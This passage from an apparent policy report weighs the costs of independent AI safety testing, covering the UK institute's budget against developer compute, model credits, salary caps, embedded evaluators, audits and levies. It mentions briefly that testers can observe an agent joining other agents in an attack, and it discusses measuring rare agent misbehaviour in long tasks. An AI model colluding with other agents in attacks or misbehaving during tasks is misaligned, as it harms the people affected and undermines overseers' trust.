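| 2026/27 to 2029/30 | Budget up 67% | R&D compute up 8-fold |

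The result for 2027/28 depends heavily on when the government spends the money. If it spent the whole £120 million that year, the Institute's budget would triple, growing faster than the developer's. Two years later the Institute's budget would be back at £60 million, while the developer would be spending eight times as much as in 2026/27.

The Institute's budget for 2025/26 would have paid for about 13 days of Anthropic's R&D compute at the early 2025 rate. The original budget for 2026/27 would have paid for about two and a half days at the early 2026 rate. The drop was due mostly to Anthropic's growth and only slightly to the cut in the Institute's budget.

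An institute's budget doesn't need to grow as fast as developers' spending, because the price of a test doesn't depend directly on that spending. But tests become more expensive as tasks get longer. At the growth rates in the earlier worked example, a flat budget would pay for only 12% to 30% as many runs after a year.

### Access, credits and pay

What an institute can test depends on its access to models as well as its budget. Britain's institute has no regulatory power, so it can test unreleased models only if developers agree to provide them. According to The Indian Express, it was the only government organisation outside the United States to get access to Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing. In June, a minister told the House of Lords that it was one of only a handful of organisations with early access to both Mythos and Fable (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

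The Institute's researchers get early access to finished models, but they don't receive information about how companies train their leading models. They can observe that an agent joins other agents in an attack, for example, but can't check whether its training rewarded collaboration. Doubling the Institute's budget would pay for more test runs but wouldn't give researchers that information.

The budget also leaves out resources that the Institute gets from others, including model access and priority use of public computing facilities that cost more than £1.5 billion. An institute with the same budget but without those facilities would have to rent computing power.

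Developers' gifts can be larger than a public budget. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which is separate from the Institute, will receive £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. At the maximum, the credits would be worth more than three years of the Institute's original £60 million annual budget.

Credits usually cost a developer less than their face value. At Anthropic's ratio of revenue to the cost of serving paying customers, providing £200 million in credits would cost about £29 million in computing, though the real cost could be higher when capacity is scarce. Credits also pay only for running models, so a tester with plenty of credits may still be unable to pay the people who design tests and check transcripts.

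Pay limits make hiring harder for a public institute. The Institute's maximum salary is £145,000, which The Indian Express converts to about $195,000. For a 2,000-hour year, that is about $98 an hour, below TasteVal's rate of $119. Many employees turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to work there. A $2 million package would cover ten salaries at the maximum, but the Institute couldn't combine them to match such an offer. It relies partly on people who want to do public service, and a larger budget may not attract many more of them unless the government also raises the limit.

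### Moving the cost to developers

Governments can also require developers to pay for evidence, or developers can volunteer to. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. The two person-years of work in OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research would cost about $476,000 at TasteVal's wage. That is nearly 5% of the American Center's annual budget, but OpenAI could easily pay it.

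Embedded evaluators may get access that a public institute can't buy. If Anthropic gives them the access it has promised, they could examine internal records and start work before a model is finished, which would give them more time to test it before release.

But the arrangement makes the evaluators dependent on the company. A developer that agrees to it voluntarily can limit what they examine, decide what they may publish or choose not to renew the agreement. The supply of experts is also limited. Eight developers with six full-time evaluators each would need 48, almost half the number of technical staff at the British Institute, and public institutes would have to compete for the same experts.

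The law can make testing duties harder to abandon. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including through adversarial tests. The EU AI Office supervises compliance, so developers pay for most routine testing and the public pays for oversight. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

An annual audit can't replace an assessment of each model. A company that releases a new model every four weeks would release about 13 between audits. The auditor could check whether the company had followed its testing procedures and kept the evidence, then repeat a sample of the tests. This would cost much less than assessing all 13 models from scratch, but it would provide weaker evidence about any model whose tests weren't repeated. If the company chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has a financial reason to keep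 it satisfied.

### Testers without a government or a product

Non-profit testers face a similar problem with less money. METR relies on donations, but its work can also depend on what developers provide. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI gave METR free computing credits, without which METR would have had to raise about $400,000 before starting. But OpenAI also controlled the records and how quickly the investigators could process them.

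Independent researchers without such help often have to accept weaker tests. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, for example, did not repeat most of its runs because of the cost. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes the Institute's conclusion that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive."

If only developers can afford the most informative tests, outsiders will find it harder to dispute a developer's claims. A university could still find a common failure for a few hundred dollars. But it would need about 3,000 runs to challenge a claim that an agent misbehaves in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs of a 40-hour task. At $4,800 each, those runs would cost $14.4 million, more than the American Center's annual budget.

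One remedy is for developers to publish transcripts that outsiders can check. This is cheaper than repeating the runs, but outsiders would have to trust that the transcripts were complete and accurate. Another is a levy to pay for independent tests. A 0.1% levy on Anthropic's R&D compute, at its spending rate in the first half of 2026, would raise about $12 million a year. Testers would still need a legal right to use the models, because a developer could otherwise pay the levy and refuse them access.
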